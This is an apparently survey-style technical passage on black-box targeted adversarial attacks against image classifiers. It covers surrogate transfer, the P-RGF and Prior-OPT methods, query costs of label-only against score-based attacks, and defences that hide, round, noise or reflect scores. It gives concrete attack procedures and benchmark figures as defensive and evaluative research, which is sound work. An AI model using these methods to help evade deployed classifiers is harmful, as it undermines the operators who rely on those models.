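ViT, a vision transformer, and CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, are both very unlike ResNet-50. Targeted examples made on a standard surrogate hardly ever cause either one to output the target label. Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of every other network they tested, and that a very robust one ignores fine patterns that ordinary networks use.

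Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Using a standard ResNet-50 and the logit loss, Zhao and colleagues reached the target on Inception v3 for 9.4 per cent of images, compared with 43.6 per cent here. Their rate on VGG16 was higher than the one here, at 62.7 per cent compared with 40.0 per cent.

Several later papers refine these techniques. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) makes the features of part of the image resemble those of the whole, and reports an average gain of 6 per cent over an earlier input transformation. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) rescales the logits before applying a loss and reports higher success rates than the logit loss. Bayesian Attack ranks first for targeted transfer in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.

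### Combining a surrogate with scores

Transfer alone has no way to correct a surrogate that points in the wrong direction. An attacker who sees scores can measure how far to trust it. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, do this in P-RGF, which stands for prior-guided random gradient-free method. One update goes as follows:

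1. Compute the surrogate's gradient and scale it to length 1. Call the result $v$.
2. Estimate the cosine $\alpha$ between $v$ and the true gradient. A finite difference gives the slope along $v$, and the slopes along a few random directions give the gradient's length.
3. Use $\alpha$ to calculate a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
4. Draw $q$ probes $u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w_i$, where each $w_i$ is a random direction perpendicular to $v$.
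5. Measure the slope along each probe, multiply the probe by it, and average the products.
6. Move the image along this estimate and project it back into the ball.

To find the best weight, Cheng and colleagues minimise the expected squared error of the estimate after the best rescaling. With $n$ input values,

$$\lambda^* = \frac{(1-\alpha^2)\,\big(\alpha^2(n+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2 nq - \alpha^4 n(n+2q-2) - 1}$$

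when $\alpha^2$ lies between $1/(n+2q-2)$ and $(2q-1)/(n+2q-2)$. Below that range the weight is 0, and above it the weight is 1.

Suppose the surrogate in the toy model depends only on the second value, so $v = (0, -1)$. The true gradient is (3, −4), so $\alpha$ is 0.8, and with two probes the best weight is about 0.67. If the probes fall on either side of $v$, they are (0.58, −0.82) and (−0.58, −0.82), with slopes of 5.0 and 1.5. The estimate is then (1.0, −2.7), which has both signs right, whereas the surrogate's gradient alone would have left the first value unchanged. If the surrogate's gradient had pointed the opposite way, the measured slope along $v$ would have been negative, and the attacker would have reversed $v$.

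With 50 probes and an image of 150,528 values, the formula gives the surrogate no weight if $\alpha$ is below 0.0026, the typical cosine of a random direction. If $\alpha$ is above 0.026, it uses the surrogate's gradient unchanged, without the 50 probe queries. A surrogate's gradient can therefore be useful even when it is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. To do as well as a surrogate with a cosine of 0.05, an attacker with random probes would need about 376 exact slopes.

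The weight is optimal for a single estimate but may not be for a whole attack. The errors of random probes differ from step to step and partly cancel, as they do in NES. A surrogate may have the same error at every step, so an attacker planning hundreds of steps may do better with more probes than the formula gives.

Cheng and colleagues derived the method for untargeted attacks and say that extending it to targeted attacks is straightforward. They report that it needs fewer queries and succeeds more often than earlier attacks. According to *Back in Black* (2021), the surrogate in the ImageNet test was a ResNet-152.

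A surrogate can also help to train a network that proposes whole changes, as in MCG (meta conditional generator). The simplest way to combine such a proposal with queries is the update from NATTACK, which shifts a distribution over changes towards those with low losses. If the proposal is poor, the update moves the distribution away from it, but this takes more queries. A learned starting point also helped NATTACK itself, though in untargeted attacks. Zheng and colleagues rank MCG first among score-based attacks and find that attacks with surrogates, including MCG and P-RGF, need fewer queries and smaller changes.

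### Combining a surrogate with labels

A label-only attacker can't measure a slope directly, but can measure the boundary radius. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, use a surrogate to predict how this radius changes as the direction turns. Along the current direction $\theta$, they find the distance $r_0$ at which the surrogate's own label changes, which takes no queries. They then differentiate

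$$h(\theta, r) = \max_{j \neq t} \hat Z_j - \hat Z_t \quad \text{at the point } x + r\,\theta/\|\theta\|_2,$$

where $\hat Z$ are the surrogate's logits. At $r = r_0$, the gradient of $h$ with respect to $\theta$ is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's boundary radius. Their attack Prior-OPT uses this gradient, scaled to length 1, as a search direction $p$:

1. Draw random directions $u_i$ and make them perpendicular to $p$ and to one another.
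2. Turn $\theta$ slightly towards each $u_i$ and query the model at the old radius, as in Sign-OPT. Add up the $u_i$ with the resulting signs and scale the sum to length 1. Call it $v_\perp$.
3. Turn $\theta$ slightly towards $p$ and measure the new radius by binary search. Do the same for $v_\perp$.
4. Estimate the gradient of the radius as

$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta + \sigma p) - g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p + \frac{g(\theta + \sigma v_\perp) - g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,v_\perp,$$

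where $\sigma$ is a small number.

5. Turn $\theta$ against this gradient, choosing the step size with further queries.

The binary searches correct for a misleading surrogate. If turning towards $p$ barely changes the radius, $p$ gets almost no weight, and if it lengthens the radius, the attack turns the other way. A second attack, Prior-Sign-OPT, avoids those searches by treating $p$ like any random direction. It uses one query to give $p$ a weight of +1 or −1, so it can reverse a misleading direction but can't reduce its weight.

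Ma and colleagues derived the expected cosine between each estimate and the true gradient. For 150,528 values and 200 directions, their formulas give approximately these results.

| Cosine of the surrogate's direction | Sign-OPT, no surrogate | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| 0.3 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.30 |

In theory, therefore, a useless surrogate only adds binary searches to Prior-OPT, while a good one improves the estimate tenfold. Prior-Sign-OPT gives the surrogate's direction the same weight as each of 199 random directions, so even a very good surrogate has little effect.

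In a targeted attack, the direction that leads to truck on the model under attack may never lead to truck on the surrogate, so the surrogate has no truck boundary along that direction to differentiate. Ma and colleagues then substitute whatever class the surrogate predicts slightly beyond the attacked model's boundary. If that is still the original class, they use the first other class the surrogate predicts along the ray. The surrogate boundary they use may therefore belong to a class other than truck, which is also the difficulty in targeted transfer.

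### What the surrogate adds to the queries

Ma and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the next class in the list as the target. The table gives the mean L2 length of the change. SVM-OPT is the variant of Sign-OPT that looks for a vector consistent with all 200 signs.

| Network | Attack | Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
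| Inception-v4 | SVM-OPT | none | 79.81 | 43.43 | 18.80 |
| Inception-v4 | Prior-Sign-OPT | two | 69.53 | 26.88 | 10.77 |
| Inception-v4 | Prior-OPT | two | 60.21 | 27.55 | 17.98 |
| ViT | Sign-OPT | none | 55.94 | 23.78 | 8.27 |
| ViT | Tangent Attack | none | 52.11 | 20.54 | 8.61 |
| ViT | Prior-Sign-OPT | two | 53.93 | 20.67 | 7.54 |
| ViT | Prior-OPT | two | 53.37 | 24.71 | 12.65 |

On Inception-v4, the surrogates make the perturbation considerably smaller. On ViT, Prior-Sign-OPT does only slightly better than Sign-OPT, and the Tangent Attack, which uses no surrogate, matches Prior-Sign-OPT through most of the attack. Prior-OPT ends up doing much worse than Sign-OPT, although the theory predicts it should have the best gradient estimates.

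Poor surrogates can't be the only reason, since Prior-Sign-OPT uses the same surrogates and finishes ahead. The binary searches are a more likely cause. Like OPT, Prior-OPT subtracts two nearly equal radii, and late in an attack their true difference may be smaller than the search error. The surrogate's direction could then get a large weight by chance. This explanation fits the results on ViT, where adding a second surrogate improved Prior-Sign-OPT's final distance from 8.05 to 7.54 but worsened Prior-OPT's from 11.07 to 12.65.

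The clearest ablation keeps the attack and the number of queries fixed and varies the number of surrogates. Its distances suggest that the attacks were untargeted. Against ResNet-101, Prior-OPT reached a mean distance of 7.10 after 2,000 queries with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, compared with 21.24 for Sign-OPT. Four more surrogates reduced it only to 5.40. Against a Swin Transformer, ResNet-50 alone reduced the distance from 53.40 to 39.45, and adding ConViT, another transformer, reduced it to 17.98. After 10,000 queries, ResNet-50 alone made almost no difference against the Swin Transformer, reducing the distance from 9.90 to 9.63. One surrogate similar to the model under attack seems to help more than several dissimilar ones, and its advantage shrinks as queries accumulate.

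In the targeted test by Brunner and colleagues, the surrogate hardly changed the median number of queries.

### Does a surrogate close the gap between scores and labels?

In theory, a surrogate should narrow the gap between label-only and score-based attacks. With 200 directions and no surrogate, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 80 per cent as large when the estimate uses labels as when it uses exact slopes. If both attackers add a surrogate direction with a cosine of 0.05 to the true gradient and weight it correctly, that ratio rises to about 94 per cent, because both estimates then rely mostly on the surrogate. These figures exclude the queries that a label-only attacker needs to reach the boundary and return to it.

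Pure transfer uses neither the target model's scores nor its labels, so the gap between score-based and label-only attacks does not apply to it. With a bound of 16/255, the best label-only attack in the test by Suya and colleagues reached the target class 20 per cent of the time within 10,000 queries. Zhao and colleagues reached it for 72.5 per cent of images on DenseNet-121 without any queries. With four ResNets as surrogates and ten fixed target classes, their rate was 99.4 per cent, and 92.6 per cent with half the bound. The tests used different images and models, but the difference is large. An attacker who has a similar enough surrogate loses little when an operator withholds the scores.

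A dissimilar surrogate does not close the gap between score-based and label-only attacks. Targeted examples made on a standard ResNet-50 transferred to a ViT only 3.9 per cent of the time, and Ma and colleagues found that surrogates barely improved targeted label-only attacks on ViTs. Surrogates also help attackers who see scores, so a fair comparison has to give both kinds of attack the same surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave a weaker query attack access to surrogates and overturned a published claim that a newer method was better. None of the targeted experiments above compares score-based and label-only attacks using the same surrogates.

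### What the attacker must already have

Nearly all these experiments use surrogates trained on the same thousand ImageNet classes as the model under attack. The attacker therefore starts with a network that has the target class among its outputs and probably learned it from the same photographs. Suya and colleagues classify attackers by the quality and quantity of their data, and treat access to pretrained models separately, because an attacker may be able to download such models without having the data.

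The logit attack needs one pretrained network and took about three seconds of computation per image. The slightly robust surrogates need adversarial training, though Springer and colleagues could download theirs. Prior-OPT needs a surrogate and an image that the attacked model already assigns to the target class. GuidedRay, from Yuan and colleagues, needs target-class images but no surrogate, so it suits an attacker who can collect such images but has no similar model.

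An attacker without a suitable network can use queries to build one. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work that generated synthetic inputs, used the model under attack to label them, and trained a substitute on those labels. The method needs no scores, but those tests used small image collections. Suya and colleagues describe attacks that fine-tune an existing surrogate on the returned labels, or adjust the weights of several surrogates during the attack. These queries count towards the query budget, but the attacker can reuse the surrogate for every later image.

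## How many more queries labels cost than scores

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with three levels of feedback. They used an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and a randomly chosen target class for each image.

| Feedback | Images | Success rate | Median queries | Multiple of the first median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | 1 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | 4.3 |
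| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | 234 |

On these figures, an attacker who sees only the top score needs about four times as many queries as one who sees every score, and an attacker who sees only the label needs 234 times as many.

### Where the factor of 234 comes from

Most of the factor comes from how the three algorithms work. The attack with all the scores starts at the original image, while the other two start at a photograph of the target class and have to move back toward the original, which accounts for much of the factor of 4.3. The remaining factor of 54 comes almost entirely from the 50 noisy copies that stand in for each missing score. An attack that sees only labels doesn't need that many copies. With one copy per probe, the same number of steps would take about 54,000 queries, less than five times the median with all the scores, although the gradient estimates would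 be noisier and the attack would therefore need more steps.

The gap looks even larger at a fixed query budget. With the published settings, shrinking the box around the original image to the norm bound takes at least 22,500 queries when the attacker sees the top score, and at least 1.1 million when the attacker sees only the label. Neither attack can therefore succeed within 20,000 queries, by which point the attack that sees all the scores has succeeded on more than half of the images. The label-only attack still has no successes at one million queries.

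The success rates are less informative because the label-only attack ran on only 100 images. Its 90 per cent success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 83 to 95 per cent, so the difference from 93.6 per cent could easily be chance. Zheng and colleagues give another reason to be careful with small samples. In their benchmark, an attack's results varied widely between single images of the same class but barely changed from one set of 1,000 ImageNet images to another.

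### Other algorithms give other ratios

The Square Attack later reached every target on the same network at the same bound, with a median of 2,859 queries. Comparing it with the label-only attack of 2018 would raise the ratio from 234 to more than 900, but only because score-based attacks had improved. Label-only attacks have improved too. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump needs more than 20,000 queries to bring half of the images within 0.05. That is at least seven times the Square Attack's median, but the networks differ and the experiment doesn't show how many more than 20,000 queries HopSkipJump would need.

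The ratio also depends on the network, so a ratio measured on Inception v3 may not hold for others. Zheng and colleagues ran untargeted tests on five ImageNet networks and divided each attack's average number of queries by its success rate. By this measure, most attacks did worse on a vision transformer and on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception v3 was about as hard as the transformer and ConvNeXt for some attacks, including Sign-OPT, which uses only labels, and the bandit method, which uses scores.

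A fairer comparison uses the same images, bound and query limit for both kinds of attacker, and the best attack available to each. The experiment by Suya and colleagues comes closest to this. With 10,000 queries and a bound of about 0.063, the best label-only attack reached 20 per cent of its targets, while attacks that saw all the scores reached nearly 100 per cent. Label-only attacks clearly need more queries, but the experiment doesn't give a ratio, because nobody knows how many queries the best label-only attack would have needed to catch up.

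### Label-only attacks in 2026

Yuan and colleagues compared their attack, GuidedRay, with five other label-only attacks. They used 1,000 correctly classified images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and chose target classes at random. Every attack except RayS received one image of the target class. The L-infinity bound was 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-50 as the network, and 0.2 for ImageNet, with a DenseNet-121. The table gives success rates within 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

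| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | CIFAR-100, 5,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Tangent Attack | 9.1% | 51.0% | 15.5% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| BounceAttack | 10.8% | 69.5% | 26.1% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 30.4% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

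GuidedRay leads throughout, most clearly at low query counts. On ImageNet it needed 1,647 queries to reach a success rate of 30 per cent, while HopSkipJump, the next fastest, needed 4,043. By 5,000 queries its lead over HopSkipJump was less than five percentage points.

The ImageNet results look better than they are because the bound is four times as large as in the 2018 experiment. A bound of 0.2 lets each value change by up to 51 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, while 0.05 allows fewer than 13. GuidedRay's median of 645 queries on ImageNet is far below the 11,550 that NES needed with all the scores, but it covers only successful attempts. Since 59.8 per cent of attempts failed, the median over all attempts is more than 5,000.

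More photographs of the target class raised GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries from 40.2 per cent to 57.9 with three photographs, 71.4 with ten and 77.4 with thirty. On CIFAR-10, the rate rose from 81.0 per cent with one photograph to 91.1 with ten. An attacker can thus make up for some of the missing feedback by collecting pictures, which takes no queries to the model.

The comparison included no score-based attack, but earlier results allow a rough comparison with one on ImageNet. The Square Attack reached more than half of its targets within 5,000 queries at a bound of 0.05. It could do at least as well on the same network at 0.2, because any change within 0.05 is also within 0.2. GuidedRay with one photograph reached 40.2 per cent at 0.2. Scores give the attacker an advantage even when the label-only attacker has a bound four times as loose. The size of the advantage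 is unclear because the two attacks faced different networks, and because the Square Attack would probably do much better at 0.2.

The same argument doesn't work for CIFAR-10. The NES attack reached 99.6 per cent of its targets there, but with a looser bound than GuidedRay's (0.05 against 0.03) and with up to a million queries.

### Score-based and label-only attacks in one benchmark

BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, should make such comparisons easier. It puts 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks into a common code base and runs them with and without a target, under L-infinity and L2 bounds. For ImageNet, it uses 1,000 images, one from each class. The targeted tests use a ResNet-50, bounds of 0.03 in L-infinity and 3 in L2, and up to 100,000 queries. The target is the class with the median logit for the original image, so it is neither especially easy nor hard to reach.

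The researchers chose the large budget because most of the attacks would not have reached the target on even one image with 10,000 queries. The score-based attacks of Suya and colleagues nearly always succeeded within that number, but the bounds explain at least part of the difference, since 0.03 is less than half of 0.063.

Targeted attacks in the benchmark needed more queries than untargeted ones and succeeded less often. The best label-only attack was CISA, which uses a surrogate's gradients to find an intermediate adversarial example and then uses labels to reduce the change. MCG, the best score-based attack, also uses a surrogate but in a different way, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the value of scores. For undefended networks, the paper plots the targeted results and describes only the rankings in the text, so it gives no number for the extra queries that label-only attacks need.

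Some of its other tests measure the two kinds of attack differently. To show how results depend on the query budget, Zheng and colleagues plot the success rate for score-based attacks, but the mean squared difference between the original and the changed image for label-only attacks. They leave label-only attacks out of their test of different norm bounds because, they say, such attacks start from an adversarial image and have no fixed ball to search. That reason is unconvincing, because Yuan and colleagues counted how often the final image lay within the bound.

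### Why two studies disagree about RayS

Zheng and colleagues rank RayS first among label-only attacks based on random search, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. They report a targeted success rate above 70 per cent even on defended ImageNet models. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, however, RayS never reached the target on ImageNet.

The difference in norm bounds can't explain this, because the benchmark's bound of 0.03 is much tighter than the 0.2 that Yuan and colleagues allowed, and a tighter bound should have made RayS do worse there.

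The larger query budget is also a poor explanation. Yuan and colleagues gave RayS 10,000 queries to find a first direction that reaches the target, and the benchmark allowed 100,000 for the whole attack. But until RayS finds such a direction, each test flips a single block of its starting direction, in which every entry is +1, and the blocks keep shrinking. At one query per test, a block covers about 18 of the 150,528 values after 10,000 queries. At the far end of the range, the tested picture is white except for a short coloured streak. The next 90,000 queries would test pictures even closer to plain white, which the model is unlikely to classify as a truck if it did not classify the earlier ones that way.

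The starting point is a more plausible explanation. Yuan and colleagues ran RayS in its original form, without a photograph of the target class. The benchmark's common procedure starts every label-only attack from a point that already meets the attack's goal. If this also applied to RayS, the attack began with a direction that the original version could not find. But one photograph may not be enough, since GuidedRay, which tries many variations of one, found a working direction for only 42 per cent of ImageNet images.

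The success rates reported by Zheng and colleagues could also depend on which images they counted. When they plotted how hard different images are, they left out those on which a label-only attack found no starting point. If they also left such images out of their success rates, those rates overstate how often RayS succeeds, because it seldom fails once it has a direction. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues found that RayS succeeded on 38.9 per cent of all images within 5,000 queries, and that it found a first direction for only 41.6 per cent even with 10,000. Counting only the images with a direction would raise its success rate to more than 90 per cent.

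The benchmark paper doesn't describe how RayS started in the targeted tests or whether failed starts counted, so the disagreement is unresolved. An attacker who runs the published version of RayS against a chosen ImageNet class should expect the result that Yuan and colleagues reported.

### A comparison inside a diffusion model

In another experiment, a score-based attack beat a label-only attack that had ten times as many queries. Both attacks, described in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, alter the internal representation from which a diffusion model generates the image. The label-only attack is a version of HopSkipJump. The score-based attack estimates a gradient from random probes, as NES does, but compares each probe with the current point instead of with the opposite probe. The table gives the share of images that a ResNet-50 still classified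 correctly after the attack, so lower is stronger.

| Attack | 360 queries | 720 queries | 3,600 queries | 7,200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 37.9% | 39.4% | 41.3% | 45.2% |
| Score-based | 20.8% | 10.3% | not tested | not tested |

The label-only attack became weaker with more queries because of rounding, not because it lacked information. Its images lie right on the decision boundary, and rounding to 8-bit values shifts many of them back into the original class. This happens more often as further queries bring the image closer to the original. An attacker could avoid the problem by stopping a little further inside the wrong class, or by rounding each image before the query. The tenfold difference in queries therefore exaggerates the value of scores. The gap at 360 queries is a better guide, although rounding probably contributes to it too.

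This is only indirect evidence about targeted attacks within a norm bound, because neither attack had to reach a class chosen in advance or limit how far the pixel values moved. The score-based attack had a limit on how far it could move the internal representation at each step. The label-only attack had no such limit, which should have helped it.

### How much one label can reveal

Do labels contain too little information for an efficient attack? With a thousand classes, one label carries at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. For a targeted attack, what matters is mostly whether the label is the target, which is at most one bit. If the attacker expects the target label with probability $q$, the answer is worth

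$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits on average. This is one bit when both answers are equally likely, and almost nothing when the attacker can predict the answer.

Most queries near the original image have predictable answers, so they give little information. The same is true of the search for a first direction on ImageNet. Only 0.52 per cent of directions taken from photographs of other classes ever reached the target, so learning whether one of them does gives about 0.05 bits of information. For directions taken from photographs of the target class, the share was 10.12 per cent, which gives about 0.47 bits.

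The earlier example with 40 blocks shows what this means for the number of queries. The attacker had to get at least 31 of 40 signs right, which only one pattern in about 2,900 does. Call this share $\rho$, and suppose that the attacker has no idea which signs are right and learns only whether the label is the target. As long as every answer is "no", the answers give the attacker no reason to choose one next query over another. The queries might as well come from a list written in advance, so the chance of success within $Q$ queries is at most

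$$P \le Q\rho.$$

An attacker who sees only labels therefore needs at least 1,470 queries for an even chance of success, while one who sees the scores succeeds after about 22 flips. No algorithm can beat this limit if the attacker never sees the target label before succeeding.

A photograph of the target class removes the restriction, because the attacker can then make queries near the boundary, where both answers occur. After $Q$ answers of "yes" or "no", there are at most $2^Q$ different patterns that the attacker could settle on, so the limit becomes

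$$P \le 2^Q\rho.$$

The minimum for an even chance of success is now only 11 queries. A simple method comes reasonably close in this example because the slopes are constant. The attacker uses about ten queries to find a point just short of the boundary on the line between the two images, then raises one block at a time. If the label becomes truck, raising that block helps, and if not, lowering it does. After 40 of these queries, the attacker knows whether to raise or lower each block and can make all the changes to the original image. An attacker who sees the scores needs 22 queries on average and 40 at most, so the total of about 50 with labels alone is roughly twice the average with scores.

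The assumption of constant slopes does not hold for a neural network. The boundary point may be very far from the original image, so the signs that help there may not help at the original. Label-only attacks must therefore repeat the measurement each time they move closer, and HopSkipJump uses hundreds of queries per round to do this.

### Optimising from comparisons

Many score-based attacks also get no more than one bit from each query. SignHunter and the Square Attack use the scores only to check whether a change improved the loss, and ignore by how much. They still do very well, so the main advantage of scores is that the attacker can use them to compare any two images, including two on the same side of the decision boundary. A single label shows only which side an image is on.

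Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied how well an algorithm can minimise a function if each query reveals only which of two points has the lower value. They proved that for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, such comparisons allow the same rate of convergence as function values with random noise. Algorithms with access to gradients can do better than either.

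A label-only attacker who holds a boundary point can make such comparisons, as Sign-OPT and RayS do when they test a new direction with one query. If the theorem applied to the radius, losing the scores would slow convergence by at most a constant factor, apart from the queries needed to measure the radius after each improvement. This would fit the earlier calculation for Sign-OPT, in which labels required only about 57 per cent more directions than exact slopes.

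The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks, for three reasons. First, it assumes strong convexity, but the boundary radius isn't even convex unless it is constant. Second, it assumes that the algorithm can compare any two points, but a label-only attacker can't compare two directions that both miss the target class. Third, it contrasts comparisons with noisy function values, but a classifier usually returns the same scores every time, to many digits. Exact scores can be more useful than noisy ones, so losing them could hurt an attacker more than the theorem implies.

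## Hiding, rounding or disturbing the scores as a defence

Hiding or altering the scores can make targeted adversarial examples harder to find, but it cannot ensure that none exist within the norm bound, because whether an image is a targeted adversarial example depends only on the label the model gives it.

### Search cost and robustness

Let $A$ be the set of all valid images within the norm bound that the model assigns to the target class. The attacker needs only one of them. Hiding or falsifying the scores while keeping every label leaves $A$ unchanged, because $A$ doesn't depend on the scores. In the toy model, whose margin is $-0.7 + 3a - 4b$, the change (0.12, −0.12) produces the label truck whatever scores the service reports. Suppose retraining halves the slopes, so that the margin becomes $-0.7 + 1.5a - 2b$. With a bound of 0.12, the best change now gives a margin of −0.28, so $A$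 is empty and no number of queries will produce a successful attack.

An attacker can always ignore altered scores and use only the labels. If the service computes the alteration from the true scores, an attacker who had those scores could also make the same alteration. The best achievable success rates with $Q$ queries therefore satisfy

$$S_{\text{label}}(Q) \le S_{\text{altered}}(Q) \le S_{\text{all}}(Q).$$

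Rounding or disturbing the scores can never protect a model better than hiding them, but it still gives honest users some indication of the model's confidence.

### Labels, short lists and rounded scores

If a service returns only labels, a finite difference is zero unless the two probes fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary, so the attacker has to use the slower methods compared in the last section. The model stays as accurate, but users lose all information about its confidence. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) object in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that real applications need a model to indicate when it is likely to be wrong. Returning a list of the top few classes keeps some of that information and usually leaves out a randomly chosen target class, but it does not hinder untargeted attacks.

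Rounding can also erase a finite difference. Suppose the toy model has only two classes, so a margin of −0.7 gives truck a probability of 0.3318, and the service returns two decimals. The attacker moves the first value by 0.001 each way. The true probabilities are 0.3325 and 0.3311, but the service returns 0.33 for both, so the estimated slope is zero. If the attacker moves the value by 0.05 each way instead, the service returns 0.37 and 0.30. These convert to margins of −0.532 and −0.847, which give a slope of 3.15, close to the true value of 3. Moving the second value by the same amount gives an estimated slope of −4.06, close to the true value of −4. Both signs are right, so the attacker's next signed step is the same as with exact scores.

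Larger probes work less well on a real network because its gradient changes from point to point. In untargeted tests on ImageNet, NES failed on 5.1 per cent of images with a probe size of 0.01 and on 22.8 per cent with 0.05 (Qin, Fan and colleagues, *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, 2021).

An attacker could also use the rounding. Near the original image, the returned score jumps from 0.33 to 0.34, and binary search can locate that jump in any direction. The attacker can then compare directions by their distance to the jump, as label-only attacks compare them by their distance to the decision boundary. In the toy model, the margin has to rise by only 0.014 to reach the jump, compared with 0.7 to reach the boundary, so the attacker can start from the original image.

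None of this helps if the target's score rounds to zero. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 200 classes can have a probability of 0.005 or more. With a thousand classes and two decimals, at least 800 show as 0.00. If the target is chosen at random, rounding therefore works much like a short list, and the attacker may have to start from a photograph of the target class. Rounding to two decimals changes no probability by more than 0.005, so it affects users little. It has no effect on label-only attacks. The case for rounding rests on this arithmetic, since none of the evaluations below covers rounding.

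### Random noise

Noise in the scores affects small probes most. If each returned margin has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the error of a two-sided finite difference has standard deviation $s/(\sqrt{2}\,h)$, where $h$ is the probe size. With $s = 0.01$ and the ZOO attack's probe of 0.0001, this is about 71, while the slope in the toy model is 3. Increasing the probe to 0.05 reduces it to 0.14. The attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers, but reducing the standard deviation from 71 to 1 takes about 5,000 repetitions.

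*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) tested this defence against ZOO and the attack of Ilyas and colleagues. Noise with a variance of 0.0001 was equally effective against targeted and untargeted attacks and did not change the model's performance. However, an attacker with full access overcame the noise by averaging over a few samples.

Qin and colleagues add the noise to the input instead. If the attacker's probe has size $\mu$ and the service adds Gaussian noise of size $\nu$ to each query, the measured slope is

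$$\frac{f(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - f(x + \nu v_2)}{\mu} \approx g \cdot u + \frac{\nu}{\mu}\, g \cdot (v_1 - v_2),$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $u$ the attacker's probe, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the service's noise. The last term is typically $\sqrt{2}\,\nu/\mu$ times as large as the slope the attacker wants. With $\nu = 0.02$ and $\mu = 0.001$, it is 28 times as large. Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries that grows with the square of $\nu/\mu + \sqrt{2}/2$. This shows how many queries are enough, not how many an attack must use. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, make the same objection and say that a defence needs a lower bound.

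Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, report that even small input noise stops most query attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues think such results overestimate how well small noise protects a model, because attackers can respond with larger probes. When the noise and the probe both had size 0.01, NES succeeded on almost all CIFAR-10 images.

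Averaging repeated queries helps some attacks more than others. With noise of 0.02 and a limit of 10,000 queries, repeating each query ten times reduced the Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3 to 17.1 per cent. It slightly raised the failure rate of NES, from 76.2 to 78.1 per cent, because NES could then take fewer steps. Even unlimited averaging gives only the score of a smoothed version of the model.

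Qin and colleagues then compared defences using the best probe size and number of repetitions for each attack. The table shows untargeted results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | NES failure rate | Square Attack failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 10.1% |
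| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training, noise of 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 38.6% |

Noise alone lowers accuracy by about two percentage points and still lets the Square Attack succeed on nine images out of ten. It works much better when combined with adversarial training, partly because a network trained that way tolerates more noise.

Input noise also affects label-only attacks, because it makes labels near the boundary random. In the toy model, noise of 0.02 shifts the margin by about 0.1, so an image with a margin of 0.05 is labelled truck only 69 per cent of the time. A binary search will sometimes go the wrong way, so the attacker has to repeat queries. But the share of truck labels rises with the margin, so the attacker can use the repeated queries to estimate the margin. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues adds its own noise to get this estimate,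 but here the defence would already add it.

### Scores that mislead the search

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), the defence of Chen and colleagues, alters the scores so that changes which help the attack appear to hurt it. Let the lead $\ell$ be the top class's logit minus the runner-up's. The simplest version divides the possible leads into intervals of length 6 and reports $2c - \ell$, the reflection of the lead about the midpoint $c$ of its interval. When the true lead falls from 5 to 4, the reported lead rises from 1 to 2. A finite difference then has the right size but the wrong sign, and a random search rejects the changes it should keep.

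AAA also adjusts the reported confidence to improve *calibration*. In a well-calibrated model, predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, AAA reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.52 to 2.46 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged. Adding noise to the input increased the gap to 6.32 per cent.

In a targeted test on CIFAR-10 with random targets and a bound of 8/255 (about 0.031), the Square Attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 2.84 per cent within 2,500 queries. With AAA, accuracy stayed at 91.62 per cent, compared with 82.72 per cent for an adversarially trained model. But AAA removed practically none of the adversarial examples. The protected model gives practically the same labels as the undefended one, so the examples that the attack found on the undefended model would fool the protected one too.

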